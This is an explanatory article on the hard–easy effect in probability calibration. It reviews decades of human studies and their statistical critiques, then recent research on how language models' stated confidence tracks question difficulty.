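# The hard–easy effect in calibration and its bearing on forecasting AI

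## The 1977 finding and how calibration is measured

The hard–easy effect is people's tendency to state more confidence than their results justify on hard sets of questions, and less on easy ones. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff brought it to wide attention in a 1977 paper, *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More about How Much They Know?* Researchers have since found the pattern many times, but they dispute its cause. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, attribute most of it to measurement. The effect matters whenever people act on stated probabilities, which now include forecasts of AI progress and the confidence that language models attach to their own answers.

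### Measuring calibration

If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been good, and only a long run of forecasts can show otherwise. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match outcomes over such a run. When a judge (anyone who states probabilities) is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers given a probability of 80% are right. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) describes the usual check, which is to collect many answers, group them by stated probability, and work out the proportion correct in each group. Plotting that proportion against the stated probability gives a calibration curve. A perfectly calibrated judge has every point on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

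Suppose a judge answers 20 questions, each with two possible answers, and the results come out like this:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Proportion correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 100% | 5 | 4 | 80% |

The curve touches the diagonal at 60% and runs below it at 80% and 100%. Mean stated confidence is 75%, while 13 of the 20 answers, or 65%, are correct. The overconfidence score is mean confidence minus the percentage correct, here 10 percentage points; a negative score means underconfidence. Real results are often similar. *Probability Judgment Accuracy* (Yates, Zhu and colleagues, 1989) reports that on one series of general-knowledge questions in the 1977 paper, people averaged 72.4% confidence and got 63.8% right, a score of almost 9 points. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) described a typical curve, in which answers given with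 70% confidence are right about 60% of the time and answers given with 90% confidence about 75% of the time.

The overconfidence score is convenient, but it discards information. Plous illustrates this in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* with a judge whose errors cancel. The same would happen in the table above if the judge had got eight of the ten 60% answers right instead of six. The total would be 15 out of 20 and the score would be exactly zero, even though all three points would be off the diagonal.

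A second measure avoids the cancelling. The Brier score is the average squared distance between each stated probability and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so that lower is better. The meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three parts:

Brier score = c(1 − c) + (1/N) Σ nₜ(rₜ − cₜ)² − (1/N) Σ nₜ(cₜ − c)²

N is the number of answers, and c is the proportion correct overall. Group t contains the nₜ answers with stated probability rₜ, and cₜ is the proportion of them that are correct. The first term depends only on how many answers the judge got right. The second, the calibration term, is the average squared gap between the curve and the diagonal. The third, resolution, measures how well the judge separated the answers more likely to be right from the rest. For the 20 invented answers, the sum is 0.2275 + 0.02 − 0.0075 = 0.24. Because the calibration term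 squares the gaps, it is the same whether a judge is 10 points overconfident or 10 points underconfident. Researchers studying the hard–easy effect therefore rely on the signed overconfidence score, despite its faults.

Researchers collect the probabilities on one of two scales. On the half-range scale, the judge picks one of two answers (absinthe is a liqueur, or absinthe is a precious stone) and states a confidence from 50% to 100%. The scale starts at 50% because a pure guess has an even chance of being right. On the full-range scale, the judge gives a probability from 0% to 100% that a claim is true, as in most forecasting.

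On the full-range scale, overconfident forecasters give probabilities that are too low at the bottom and too high at the top, because a 10% chance of rain is also 90% confidence in a dry day. Lichtenstein and colleagues found this pattern in one set of 4,138 rain forecasts from 1962. In an earlier set, from Salt Lake City, the probabilities of rain were too high over most of the range, which is a bias towards predicting rain rather than overconfidence. Calculating an overconfidence score from full-range forecasts requires first converting every probability below 50% into confidence in the opposite claim.

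Whichever scale they use, researchers need many answers. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a judge who says 80% when the right probability is 70%, and 20% when it is 35%. They found that on a 100-question test, this judge could have up to a 50% chance of looking perfectly calibrated. Most studies therefore pool many people's answers. Pooling reduces noise in the curve, but it hides differences between individuals, and if the test is short, a few questions that mislead nearly everyone can distort the result.

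### The experiments

Hints of the effect were in print by the 1970s. In 1960 Clarke had people identify words through noise, and they were overconfident about the words that were hard to make out and underconfident about the clearer ones. Two years later Stuart Oskamp asked psychologists and students to tell psychiatric patients from medical ones by their personality-test profiles. The judges were overconfident in general but slightly underconfident on the profiles he had classed as easy, where they got 87% right with a mean confidence of 83%. Neither study set out to explain how confidence depends on difficulty, which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff made their subject.

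They began with two tasks chosen to be extremely difficult. In one, people looked at 12 children's drawings and judged whether each came from Europe or Asia. In the other, they studied charts of 12 stocks and predicted whether each would be up or down three weeks later. Participants got 53% of the drawings and 47% of the stocks right, about what they would have got by chance. Plous reports that their mean confidence was 68% and 65%, so they were overconfident by 15 and 18 points. Lichtenstein and colleagues saw "no evidence of calibration at all" in the calibration curves. Answers given with high confidence were no more likely to be correct than answers given with low confidence.

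A third task tested whether a little knowledge would help. Two groups judged whether each of 10 handwriting samples was written by a European or an American. Both groups first studied 10 other samples, but only one group saw the correct labels on them. That group got 71% right and was much better calibrated than the other group, which got 51%. Fischhoff and Slovic (1978), in *A Little Learning*, repeated the task with a short Latin sentence as the text and five minutes of study. They had picked samples that students identified about half the time and did not expect anyone to learn much from the labels, but the labelled group got 77% right with 74.5% confidence, while the unlabelled group got 53% right with 64.5% confidence. The groups differed by almost 24 points in accuracy and 10 in confidence.

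Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave general-knowledge questions to 50 graduate students in psychology to study the effect of knowledge over a wider range. They sorted the students into best and worst by their scores, and the questions into easy and hard by how many students had answered them correctly. The best students were substantially underconfident on the easy questions, and the worst students were substantially overconfident on the hard ones. A sample of undergraduates who answered different questions produced similar curves.

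Everyone in this study had taken one long test that mixed hard and easy questions, so the contrast between neighbouring questions might have affected their answers. To check this, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff made two separate tests of 50 questions each, and gave the hard one to 48 new people and the easy one to 45 others. The curves were essentially the same as those for the hard and easy parts of a mixed test, so mixing the questions does not explain the hard–easy effect.

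Another weakness, which took longer to address, came from measuring a question's difficulty by how seldom people answered it correctly. Sorting questions by the results of the same people under study exaggerates the gap between easy and hard sets. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, acknowledged this and tried a definition that did not depend on anyone's answers. Each of their 500 questions compared two numbers, such as the populations of Las Vegas and Miami, and they counted a question as easy if the larger number was a large enough multiple of the smaller. People got 81% of the easy questions and 58% of the hard ones right. The hard–easy effect still appeared. Most of the untrained participants were overconfident over the whole test, but 10 out of 12 were underconfident on the easy half.

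In the 1970s, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also found that psychology graduate students were no better calibrated on psychology than on general knowledge. They had tested this because experts might know the limits of their knowledge better in their own field. The students answered 50 questions of each kind and got 76% right on both sets, so difficulty was equal. General ability also made little difference. On two sets of 73 questions matched for difficulty, graduate students did slightly better than the usual volunteers at the two ends of the scale, but this gap was small compared with the one between hard and easy tests.

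### How far confidence follows accuracy

Across 16 experiments or parts of experiments on the half-range scale, Lichtenstein and colleagues compared mean confidence with the percentage correct. The correlation was .91, so people evidently notice when a task is harder and lower their confidence. But accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, a spread of 49 points, while mean confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%, a spread of 21. (The ends of the two ranges need not come from the same experiment.) The correlation can still be high because it measures how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is. If confidence rose by exactly one point for every ten points of accuracy, the correlation would be perfect even though calibration was terrible.

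A well-calibrated judge would give mostly 50% or 60% confidence on a hard set of questions, and rarely 90% or 100%, and would do the reverse on an easy set. People shift their confidence in the right direction, but not far enough.

The same pattern appears in Fischhoff and Slovic's first six experiments, which used the handwriting design with several other tasks. In each experiment, one group studied examples with the correct answers and another studied them without. The results for the 12 groups are listed below, from hardest to easiest.

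| Task | Answers shown in study | Correct | Mean confidence | Overconfidence score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse races | No | 39.1% | 65.1% | +26 |
| Horse races | Yes | 41.5% | 60.3% | +19 |
| Stocks | No | 44.0% | 67.1% | +23 |
| Drawings, with a warning | No | 45.6% | 62.7% | +17 |
| Stocks | Yes | 49.3% | 64.3% | +15 |
| Drawings | No | 52.3% | 67.7% | +15 |
| Handwriting | No | 53.3% | 64.5% | +11 |
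| Drawings | Yes | 54.1% | 66.7% | +13 |
| Drawings, with a warning | Yes | 57.7% | 63.1% | +5 |
| Ulcer diagnosis | No | 58.5% | 59.9% | +1 |
| Ulcer diagnosis | Yes | 76.3% | 70.2% | −6 |
| Handwriting | Yes | 77.0% | 74.5% | −3 |

The groups were small, between 22 and 47 people, so differences of a few points between neighbouring rows mean little, but the overall trend is clear. Accuracy varies by 38 points and confidence by 15, and the least confident group was far from the least accurate. Warning some groups that the task was close to impossible reduced their overconfidence only modestly.

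Lichtenstein and Fischhoff measured the shortfall in a 1980 experiment. They divided the rise in a person's mean confidence from the hard questions to the easy ones by the rise in that person's accuracy, so a ratio of 1 would mean that confidence rose as much as accuracy. The ratio averaged .37 for untrained people, which means that when their accuracy rose by 10 points, their confidence rose by less than 4. It was no better, at .30, for people who had earlier been trained in calibration. Eight people who knew the research on overconfidence, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves, averaged .60, and the best ratio in that group was .73. These experts overcorrected and were underconfident on the test as a whole, but their confidence still changed too little between hard and easy questions.

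People who know more are also better at judging how much they know, but only up to a point. In Fischhoff and Slovic's summary of the 1977 result, confidence becomes more appropriate as accuracy rises from 50% to about 75%, and less appropriate beyond that. The psychology students' results suggest that the improvement has little to do with self-knowledge as a separate skill, because knowing a field well did not improve calibration when difficulty was held equal. The improvement seems to come mostly from accuracy rising to meet a level of confidence that was already fairly high, and once accuracy has passed that level, further knowledge makes the match worse.

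This complicates any claim that one group is better calibrated than another. The trained group in the 1980 experiment had the best calibration of the three, but Lichtenstein and Fischhoff declined to conclude that it had the best judges, because its test may have happened to be about the right difficulty for it. They estimated that overconfidence would turn into underconfidence at about 63% correct for the trained group, 58% for the experts and 78% for the untrained group.

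Estimates of this crossover for untrained people agree fairly well. The two authors quoted their 1977 figure as "approximately 80%", while Fischhoff and Slovic, and Juslin and colleagues two decades later, read the same paper as giving about 75%. So on half-range questions, people without special training tend to be overconfident when they get fewer than about three in four right, and underconfident when they get more.

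## How random error, scale limits and question choice produce the effect

Untrained people cross from overconfidence to underconfidence at about 75% correct, which is also the midpoint of the half-range scale. If people held perfectly calibrated beliefs but reported them with random error, the crossover would fall in the same place. In 1994 Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu drew attention to how much over- and underconfidence such error can create. Psychologists have since argued about how much of the hard–easy effect remains after accounting for this error.

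### Random error on a scale with ends

Response error is random variation between the confidence a judge holds and the number the judge reports. Suppose a judge's inner probabilities are all correct, but the judge reports them 10 points too high half the time and 10 points too low the other half. In the middle of the scale, these errors cancel. On a pure guess, the inner probability is 50%, so the high report is 60%. The low report would be 40%, but the half-range scale stops at 50%, so the judge reports 50%. The mean report is 55%, although only 50% of the guesses are right. When the judge is certain, the reports are 90% and 100%, because the scale stops at 100%. Their mean is 95%, although every answer is right.

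This judge can be up to 5 points overconfident on hard tests, which contain many guesses, and up to 5 points underconfident on easy tests, which contain many certainties. On a test with equal numbers of guesses and certainties, the judge gets 75% right and has an overconfidence score of zero. Random error also tilts the calibration curve. Suppose the judge's beliefs are divided equally among 50%, 60% and so on up to 100%. The answers reported at 100% are then a mixture of real certainties and beliefs of 90%, and 95% of them are right. Of the answers reported at 50%, 55% are right. This is regression, which occurs because extreme reports include more than their share of errors in the extreme direction.

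Juslin and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to almost 40,000 answers from their own laboratory, adjusting only the variance of the error. The best-fitting variance was .02, which corresponds to a typical error of about 14 points, and the model closely reproduced the calibration curve. With that much error and no other fault, the model predicts a score of +6 points when people get 50% of the answers right and −6 when they get them all right.

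The close fit does not prove that the variation is random. Merkle notes in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* that error estimates of this size probably include systematic biases too, because the error term can reproduce their effects.

Response error produces more apparent overconfidence on the full-range scale. The judge in the example reports a pure guess as 40% or 60%, and a report of 40% converts to 60% confidence in the opposite claim. Confidence is therefore 60% either way, and the judge looks 10 points overconfident on guesses instead of 5. Juslin and colleagues warn that end effects on this scale are completely mixed up with overconfidence.

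### Accuracy on both axes

Because the overconfidence score is confidence minus accuracy, a graph of the score against accuracy has accuracy on both axes, and a chance error in measuring accuracy shifts a point along both at once. Juslin and colleagues call this linear dependency and illustrate it with invented data for four cases, which could be four people or four topics:

| Case | True accuracy | Mean confidence | Measured accuracy | Overconfidence score (points) |
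|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 80% | −5 |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 70% | +5 |
| 3 | 75% | 75% | 80% | −5 |
| 4 | 75% | 75% | 70% | +5 |

In this example, confidence equals true accuracy in every case, and all cases are equally hard. The measured data still show a perfect hard–easy effect, with a correlation of −1 and a crossover at 75%. Errors of this size are common. On a 50-question test, someone whose true accuracy is 75% will typically score about 6 points above or below that by luck. Luck affects mean confidence less, so mean confidence does not move enough to compensate.

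In 1999 Joshua Klayman and three colleagues published a simple remedy. They split the questions in two and used one half to measure difficulty and the other to measure overconfidence, so luck in one half did not carry over to the other. Across eight general-knowledge topics, they no longer found a significant hard–easy effect.

Linear dependency cannot explain all the older results, though. The effect also appeared when Lichtenstein and Fischhoff defined difficulty without using anyone's answers, and the gap in accuracy between their easy and hard questions was far larger than luck would produce.

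Merkle worked out in general when the effect must occur. Let d be the proportion correct on a test and f the mean confidence, so that the overconfidence score is f − d. The hard–easy effect is then a negative covariance between d and f − d, taken across tests:

cov(d, f − d) = sd(d) × [sd(f) × corr(d, f) − sd(d)]

The hard–easy effect appears when the standard deviation of accuracy across tests is greater than the standard deviation of mean confidence multiplied by the correlation between confidence and accuracy. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the effect is certain to appear if mean confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. A student who fills in confidence ratings at random shows the effect because the correlation is zero. A judge who knows the exact chance that each answer is right also shows it, because luck makes this judge's accuracy vary more than the stated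 confidence.

For judges between these extremes, Merkle used the response-error model. If inner probabilities are spread evenly over the half-range scale, the effect appears whenever the error variance is below .167, or a typical error of about 41 percentage points. Estimates from real data range from .015 to .03, or about 12 to 17 points. The result was the same for other distributions of inner probabilities and for the full-range scale. The effect disappeared only on tests where the judge was nearly certain about every question.

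Merkle concludes that we cannot tell good judges from bad ones, or one theory of confidence from another, by whether the effect is present. That seems right, but the derivation covers only the sign of the slope, not its steepness. In Merkle's model every test comes from the same pool of questions, so tests differ in difficulty only by chance. If a perfect judge took long tests that really differed in difficulty, the slope would be close to zero, so a steep slope across such tests still needs an explanation.

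### Cues and tricky questions

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, sought to explain the effect by the choice of questions. In their theory, later called an ecological model, a person asked which of two German cities is larger first tries to recall the populations. If that fails, the person looks for a cue, a fact that tends to go with size, and tries the most reliable cues first. One cue is whether a city has a football team in the top German league. The researchers checked all pairs of West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants in which only one city had such a team. That city was the larger in 91% of the pairs, and this proportion, .91, is the cue's validity.

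Someone who has learned this regularity from experience chooses the city with the team and states 91% confidence. If no cue separates the two cities, the person guesses and states 50%. Confidence therefore equals the learned validity of the cue. It should match accuracy on a representative sample, meaning pairs drawn at random from a defined class of cities.

Quiz writers usually select questions with surprising answers. Gigerenzer and colleagues give the example of whether New York or Rome is farther north. The answer is Rome, and almost everyone gets it wrong. The cues people rely on work for most pairs of cities, so people have no reason to be less confident about this one. Questions like this lower accuracy without lowering confidence, so the test is hard and the people taking it appear overconfident.

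To test the theory, they gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz two sets of questions. For the representative set, they drew 25 of the 65 large West German cities at random and used all 300 possible pairs. The selected set was 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. On the selected questions, the students got 52.9% right with 66.7% confidence, so they were overconfident by almost 14 points. On the city pairs, they got 71.7% right with 70.8% confidence, so they were underconfident by about 1 point. Warning half of the students about overconfidence beforehand made no difference. In a second experiment, with 97 students and a new random draw of cities, overconfidence was about 15 points on the selected questions and 3 points on the city pairs.

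After every 50 questions, the students also estimated how many they had answered correctly. On the general-knowledge questions, these estimates were off by only about one answer on average, although the students' confidence in single answers was far too high. They evidently had a fair idea of how hard the whole test was but did not apply it to each answer. On the city pairs, they underestimated their total by more than 9 in 50, which fits the theory if they expected the usual tricky quiz.

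To show that people weren't just well calibrated about cities, Gigerenzer and colleagues selected 50 city pairs that matched the general-knowledge questions in difficulty, and overconfidence returned. They took this as evidence that selection causes overconfidence, but the hard–easy effect predicts the same result.

### The objection that random questions are easier

Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky argued in 1992 that the difference in overconfidence between the city pairs and the general-knowledge questions could be entirely due to difficulty, because accuracy had been 72% on the city pairs and 53% on the general-knowledge questions. They also had people compare US states on population, voting rate and level of education. Accuracy was 68% for population, 51% for voting rate and 49% for education, and mean confidence was higher than accuracy on all three. Griffin and Tversky considered the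 ecological model refuted.

Juslin and colleagues reply that two of these three topics could hardly have produced a different result. On the half-range scale, mean confidence cannot fall below 50%, so when about 50% of answers are correct, the score can hardly be negative. They think a bias in thinking should also appear on easy questions. They searched for a study with representative questions, more than 75% of answers correct and significant overconfidence, and found none.

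*Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990) gives an early version of Griffin and Tversky's own explanation. People focus on the strength of evidence, such as how warm a letter of recommendation is, and pay too little attention to its weight, such as how well the writer knows the candidate. They are therefore overconfident when strong evidence has little weight, and underconfident when modest evidence has a lot of weight.

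In one study, 16 Stanford students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side 60% of the time, without knowing which side. They saw the results of some spins and estimated the probability that the coin favoured heads. The right answer depends only on how many more heads than tails came up. Five heads in five spins and 19 heads in 33 spins both put heads ahead by five, so the probability is 88% in each case. The students' median answers were 92.5% for the short run and 60% for the long one. Overall, they gave the proportion of heads nearly six times as much influence as the number of spins, when the two should have counted equally.

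In the published paper, *Decision Under Conflict*, Tversky (1992) extended this to the difficulty of questions. People weigh the arguments for each answer and state a confidence that reflects the balance, even if the arguments have little to do with the truth. For example, someone may have a vivid but nearly worthless impression that one state is better educated than another. The coin study establishes the bias for evidence presented as counts. It is harder to establish that the same bias drives confidence in remembered facts, because nobody can measure the strength and weight of an impression separately.

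Forecasts can also test the role of selection, because nobody can pick future events for having a surprising answer. The results conflict. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite a 1987 study by David Ronis and Frank Yates in which people were less overconfident about basketball games than about general knowledge, even though they got more of the games wrong. Tversky reports the opposite tendency in 111 students who forecast 12 events over the next two weeks, such as football results and television ratings. Their mean confidence was 77% and their accuracy 62%. But every student forecast the same 12 events, so one or two upsets could explain much of that gap.

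Answering Griffin and Tversky directly requires two sets of questions sampled the same way but unequal in difficulty. Ulrich Hoffrage, who helped develop the ecological model, ran such tests soon after the dispute began. In *Recognition judgments and the performance of the recognition heuristic* (2011), he reports that the first attempt failed because German students did as well on pairs of US cities (76.0% correct) as on pairs of German ones (75.7%). Yet they were 4 points overconfident about the German cities and 4 points underconfident about the American ones, so overconfidence can differ even when difficulty and sampling are the same.

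In the second attempt, a hundred students judged which of two famous people had lived longer, a hard question, and which was born earlier, an easier one. They got 57.1% and 73.5% right, and were overconfident by 5.2 and 3.3 points. The hard–easy effect was tiny. Confidence rose by almost 9 points for every 10 points of accuracy, compared with less than 4 among untrained people in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1980 experiment.

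Juslin and colleagues compared 95 selected samples of questions with 35 representative ones, all on the half-range scale. Mean confidence was 73% in both groups, but accuracy was 64% on the selected samples and 72% on the representative ones, so mean overconfidence was 9 points and 1 point. The ecological model predicts this difference, but the selected samples were also harder. To control for difficulty, Juslin and colleagues matched the 12 representative samples with accuracy below 70% to 29 selected samples of equal accuracy. Accuracy was 65% in both groups, and overconfidence was 10 points on the selected samples and 5 points on the representative ones.

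This result partly supports both sides. Question selection matters even when difficulty is equal, which Griffin and Tversky's objection does not account for. But hard representative samples still show 5 points of overconfidence, which a purely ecological model does not predict.

### What remains after correction

Across the 35 representative samples, the overconfidence score fell by about 5 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy (a slope of −.53). For the selected samples the slope was −.72. Juslin and colleagues then corrected the 17 representative samples from their own laboratory, for which they had the raw answers. The slope in these data was −.63 before correction, −.41 after correcting only for scale-end effects, and −.42 after correcting only for linear dependency, with Klayman's split. With both corrections it was −.20, which would mean 3 points of overconfidence on a test with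 50% correct and 6 points of underconfidence on one with 100% correct.

They advise caution about the last figure because they applied one correction on top of another, and the errors in each may add up. The 95% confidence interval also runs from about −.47 to +.07, so the data are compatible with no effect and with most of the original one. The correction for scale ends assumes that people's inner probabilities are right and treats the rest as error. If Merkle is correct that the error estimate includes real biases, the correction removes some of the bias it was meant to reveal.

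Juslin and colleagues also plotted the score against mean confidence instead of accuracy, and the slope almost disappeared. Whether confidence was high or low, scores for representative samples scattered around zero, and scores for selected samples scattered around 9 points of overconfidence. So before anyone knows the answers, high mean confidence is not in itself a sign of overconfidence.

Other psychologists still attributed part of the effect to the judge. In 1996 Suantak, Bolger and Ferrell defended an account based on response criteria, in which a judge feels how much better one answer seems than the other and uses cut-offs to turn that feeling into a number. When the questions get harder, the same feeling is right less often, so the judge should move the cut-offs to give it a lower number. According to the account, people move them too little. Juslin and colleagues argue that their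 corrections remove this theory's main support, but Merkle observes that the error model and the response-criteria theory can produce much the same data, so the hard–easy effect alone cannot show which is right.

The remaining slope is an artifact of scoring if it would disappear with new questions. Suppose a judge states 75% confidence on average in both chemistry and history, and gets 65% right in chemistry and 85% in history. If the difference was luck, the judge will get about 75% right in both subjects on a new test. If chemistry really is harder for this judge, who cannot tell that it is, the new test will give the same result, and the judge is reliably 10 points overconfident in chemistry and 10 points underconfident in history.

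The judge really is insensitive to difficulty, and this will mislead anyone who relies on the chemistry answers. But the judge is not biased towards confidence, because the errors balance out. Juslin and colleagues use this to question the explanation proposed by Koriat and colleagues, that people search their memories for evidence in favour of the answer they have chosen. To produce underconfidence on easy questions, people would have to start searching for evidence against their chosen answer once accuracy passed 75%.

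Response error is harder to classify. It would recur on fresh questions, because the judge with 10-point errors will still report guesses at 55% on average. It is an artifact if we want to learn what the judge believes, but someone acting on the forecast has only the reported number. Lyle Brenner's *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000) challenged Erev and his colleagues, and the answer to its title question is no, at least for people who use forecasts.

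A gap between confidence and accuracy can be real and repeatable even when the judge reasoned well. The philosopher Kevin Dorst (2020), in *Overconfidence in Overconfidence*, argues that we should often expect rational people to be miscalibrated, and that they too would show versions of the hard–easy effect. In one of his examples, an urn holds 60 coins with two heads and 40 with two tails. Someone draws a coin and plans to toss it 100 times. Before the first toss, a rational observer gives heads a 60% chance on each toss. The observer will be right about every toss or about none, because all 100 answers depend on a single draw.

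## Language models' confidence on hard and easy tasks

When language models state the probability that their answer is right, they too are overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) preregistered their analysis and gave six sets of questions to 11 models released between 2024 and mid-2025. The models' mean confidence was 88%, but only 79% of their answers were correct, so they were overconfident by 9 percentage points.

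That figure depends on the mix of questions. Five of the sets came from existing benchmarks, and averaging each over the 11 models gives these results:

| Question set | Task | Correct | Mean confidence | Overconfidence score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions, four options | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension, four options | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 |
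| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles, five options | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| HaluEval | Judging whether a supplied answer is right | 52% | 69% | +17 |

Only the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was overconfident on the two easiest sets. HaluEval does not really belong in the ranking, because its 52% is the share of the answers supplied by the researchers that were correct. The 17-point gap on HaluEval shows a tendency to accept whatever answer is offered, much as the Salt Lake City forecasters leaned towards predicting rain.

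On two-option questions, people who get 82% right are usually underconfident, but 10 of the 11 models were overconfident on BoolQ. This suggests that the models become underconfident at a higher accuracy than people do, though one set of questions is weak evidence.

The logic puzzles were hard for only some of the models. Four models got about 96% right, with a mean confidence of 94%. The other seven got 37% right, with a mean confidence of 78%. The two groups differed by 59 points in accuracy but by 16 in confidence.

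### LifeEval

In the five benchmark sets, difficulty is again measured by the judges' own errors, and the easy and hard sets differ in many ways besides difficulty. Michael and colleagues therefore designed LifeEval so that they could calculate each question's difficulty in advance.

A typical question describes an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model guesses his age at death and states the chance that the guess is within 5 years of the truth. Other questions change the sex, the starting age or the margin, which can be 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables then give the true chance that the guess is close enough:

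p = Σ Sᵢqᵢ, summed over every age i from k − r to k + r

Here k is the guessed age and r the margin in years. Sᵢ is the chance that someone who has reached the starting age lives to age i, and qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. The model's overconfidence on the question is its stated confidence minus p. The question's difficulty is 1 minus the value of p for the best possible guess.

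With a margin of 1 year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, and the true chance was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true chance was 92.0%. The questions differed only in the margin, but the models were overconfident by about 25 points at 1 year and underconfident by about 11.5 points at 20 years.

Michael and colleagues also calculated a hard–easy coefficient for each model, the slope of its overconfidence score against difficulty. If a model states the same confidence on every question, each 10-point rise in difficulty adds about 10 points of overconfidence, and the coefficient is 1. If its confidence falls by as much as the true chance does, the coefficient is 0. The last column below shows the share of answers that seemed to draw on memorised life tables.

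| Model | Type | Mean true chance | Mean confidence | Hard–easy coefficient | Memorised tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 54.4% | 57.2% | .053 | 71.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.8% | 53.4% | .092 | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 54.5% | 53.1% | .180 | 0.1% |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54.2% | 54.1% | .189 | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 53.8% | 63.6% | .192 | 34.9% |
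| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 54.0% | 49.8% | .327 | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 54.5% | 59.8% | .604 | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 53.3% | 63.7% | .782 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 53.5% | 72.0% | .874 | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 48.4% | 59.9% | .941 | 9.9% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 53.0% | 79.8% | .996 | 0.0% |

The mean coefficient was .168 for the reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, and .732 for the chat models. The two groups' guesses were almost equally good, so a difference in accuracy cannot explain the gap.

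Memorised tables could explain some of it. When Michael and colleagues kept only the answers with no sign of memorisation, the means were .197 and .728. But this left fewer than 50 answers each from DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and o3's coefficient rose to .412. The two Claude Sonnet models are better evidence, because they rarely used the tables and still had coefficients of .177 and .264 on hundreds of answers. Training in reasoning may not be the cause, because the reasoning models also differ from most of the chat models in other ways.

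LifeEval avoids two of the problems in the human studies. It measures difficulty from life tables, so luck in a model's answers cannot create a hard–easy slope, and nobody picked the questions for having surprising answers. Response error and the ends of the scale can still affect the results, but normally distributed random error of the size Juslin and colleagues estimated for people would raise the mean reported confidence on the 1-year questions by only about 2 points, compared with the actual excess of almost 25.

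Michael and colleagues attribute the effect to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy. The coefficient alone cannot establish this, because it would be about 1 both for a model that always stated 80% confidence and for a model whose stated confidence was random.

### Other tests of difficulty

From the 1-year to the 20-year questions, the models' confidence rose by almost 6 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy. This is not comparable with the 1980 figure for untrained people, because their confidence scale started at 50%.

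In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison between models and the people in a 2008 study by Don Moore and Paul Healy. They gave three models from 2024 (Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o) multiple-choice science questions at high-school, college and expert level. The models' confidence changed less with difficulty than people's did. GPT-4o got 95% of the high-school biology questions right with a calibration error of 3 points, but 35% of the expert chemistry questions with an error of 48 points. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in either direction, across groups of answers with similar confidence. The people and the models answered different questions because the original quiz was unavailable.

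Xu and colleagues then asked the models how many of ten questions they could answer, without having them answer any. GPT-4o's confidence followed difficulty more closely, and its error on expert chemistry fell to 16 points. The change mostly lowered the other two models' confidence. This helped on hard questions, but Claude's error on college biology rose from 4 points to 17.

Adding answer options can make the same questions easier. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, tested GPT-4o and five other models of its generation on short factual questions, with and without four answer options. The options raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 35% to 73% and reduced its calibration error from 45 points to under 4. The error fell for all six models.

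*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.2 mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash. The models answered questions from 38 tasks and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. All 12 were more overconfident on the hard tasks than on the standard ones, and average overconfidence was 42 points on the hard tasks and 20 on the standard ones. Only Claude 4.5 Sonnet was underconfident on the standard tasks, by less than 3 points. These scores treat a rescaled rating as a probability, so the difference between the two sets of tasks is more trustworthy than the exact point at which a score reaches zero.

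The models also rated how much effort each question had taken. When the researchers reversed these ratings, so that low effort counted as a prediction of success, the mean score was about zero on the standard tasks and 13 points on the hard ones. So the effort ratings also show a hard–easy effect, but a smaller one.

In all these results, models are more miscalibrated on hard questions, and where the direction of the error there is known, it is overconfidence. Underconfidence on easy questions is clear in Michael and colleagues' data but nearly absent from Bhattacharyya and colleagues'. The finding that models are less sensitive to difficulty than people comes from chat models, and GPT-4o's coefficient of .604 on LifeEval is consistent with it. The finding may not hold for reasoning models.

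Models' behaviour contains information about difficulty. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, measured the difficulty of mathematics problems by how many other models got them wrong, which keeps a model's own errors out of the measure. They then reworded each problem in seven ways. The more often a model's answer changed, the harder the problem tended to be for the other models, with rank correlations of .53 and .56 on two benchmarks. The link remained among problems the model had answered correctly. Models' stated difficulty ratings can be much less informative. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models taking a graduate economics exam could pick out the very hardest tasks, but their difficulty ratings for the rest barely tracked their success.

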